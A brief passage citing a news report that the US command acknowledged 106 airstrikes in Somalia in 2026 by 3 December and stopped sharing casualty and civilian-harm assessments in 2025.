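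Later strikes will be even harder to assess. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.
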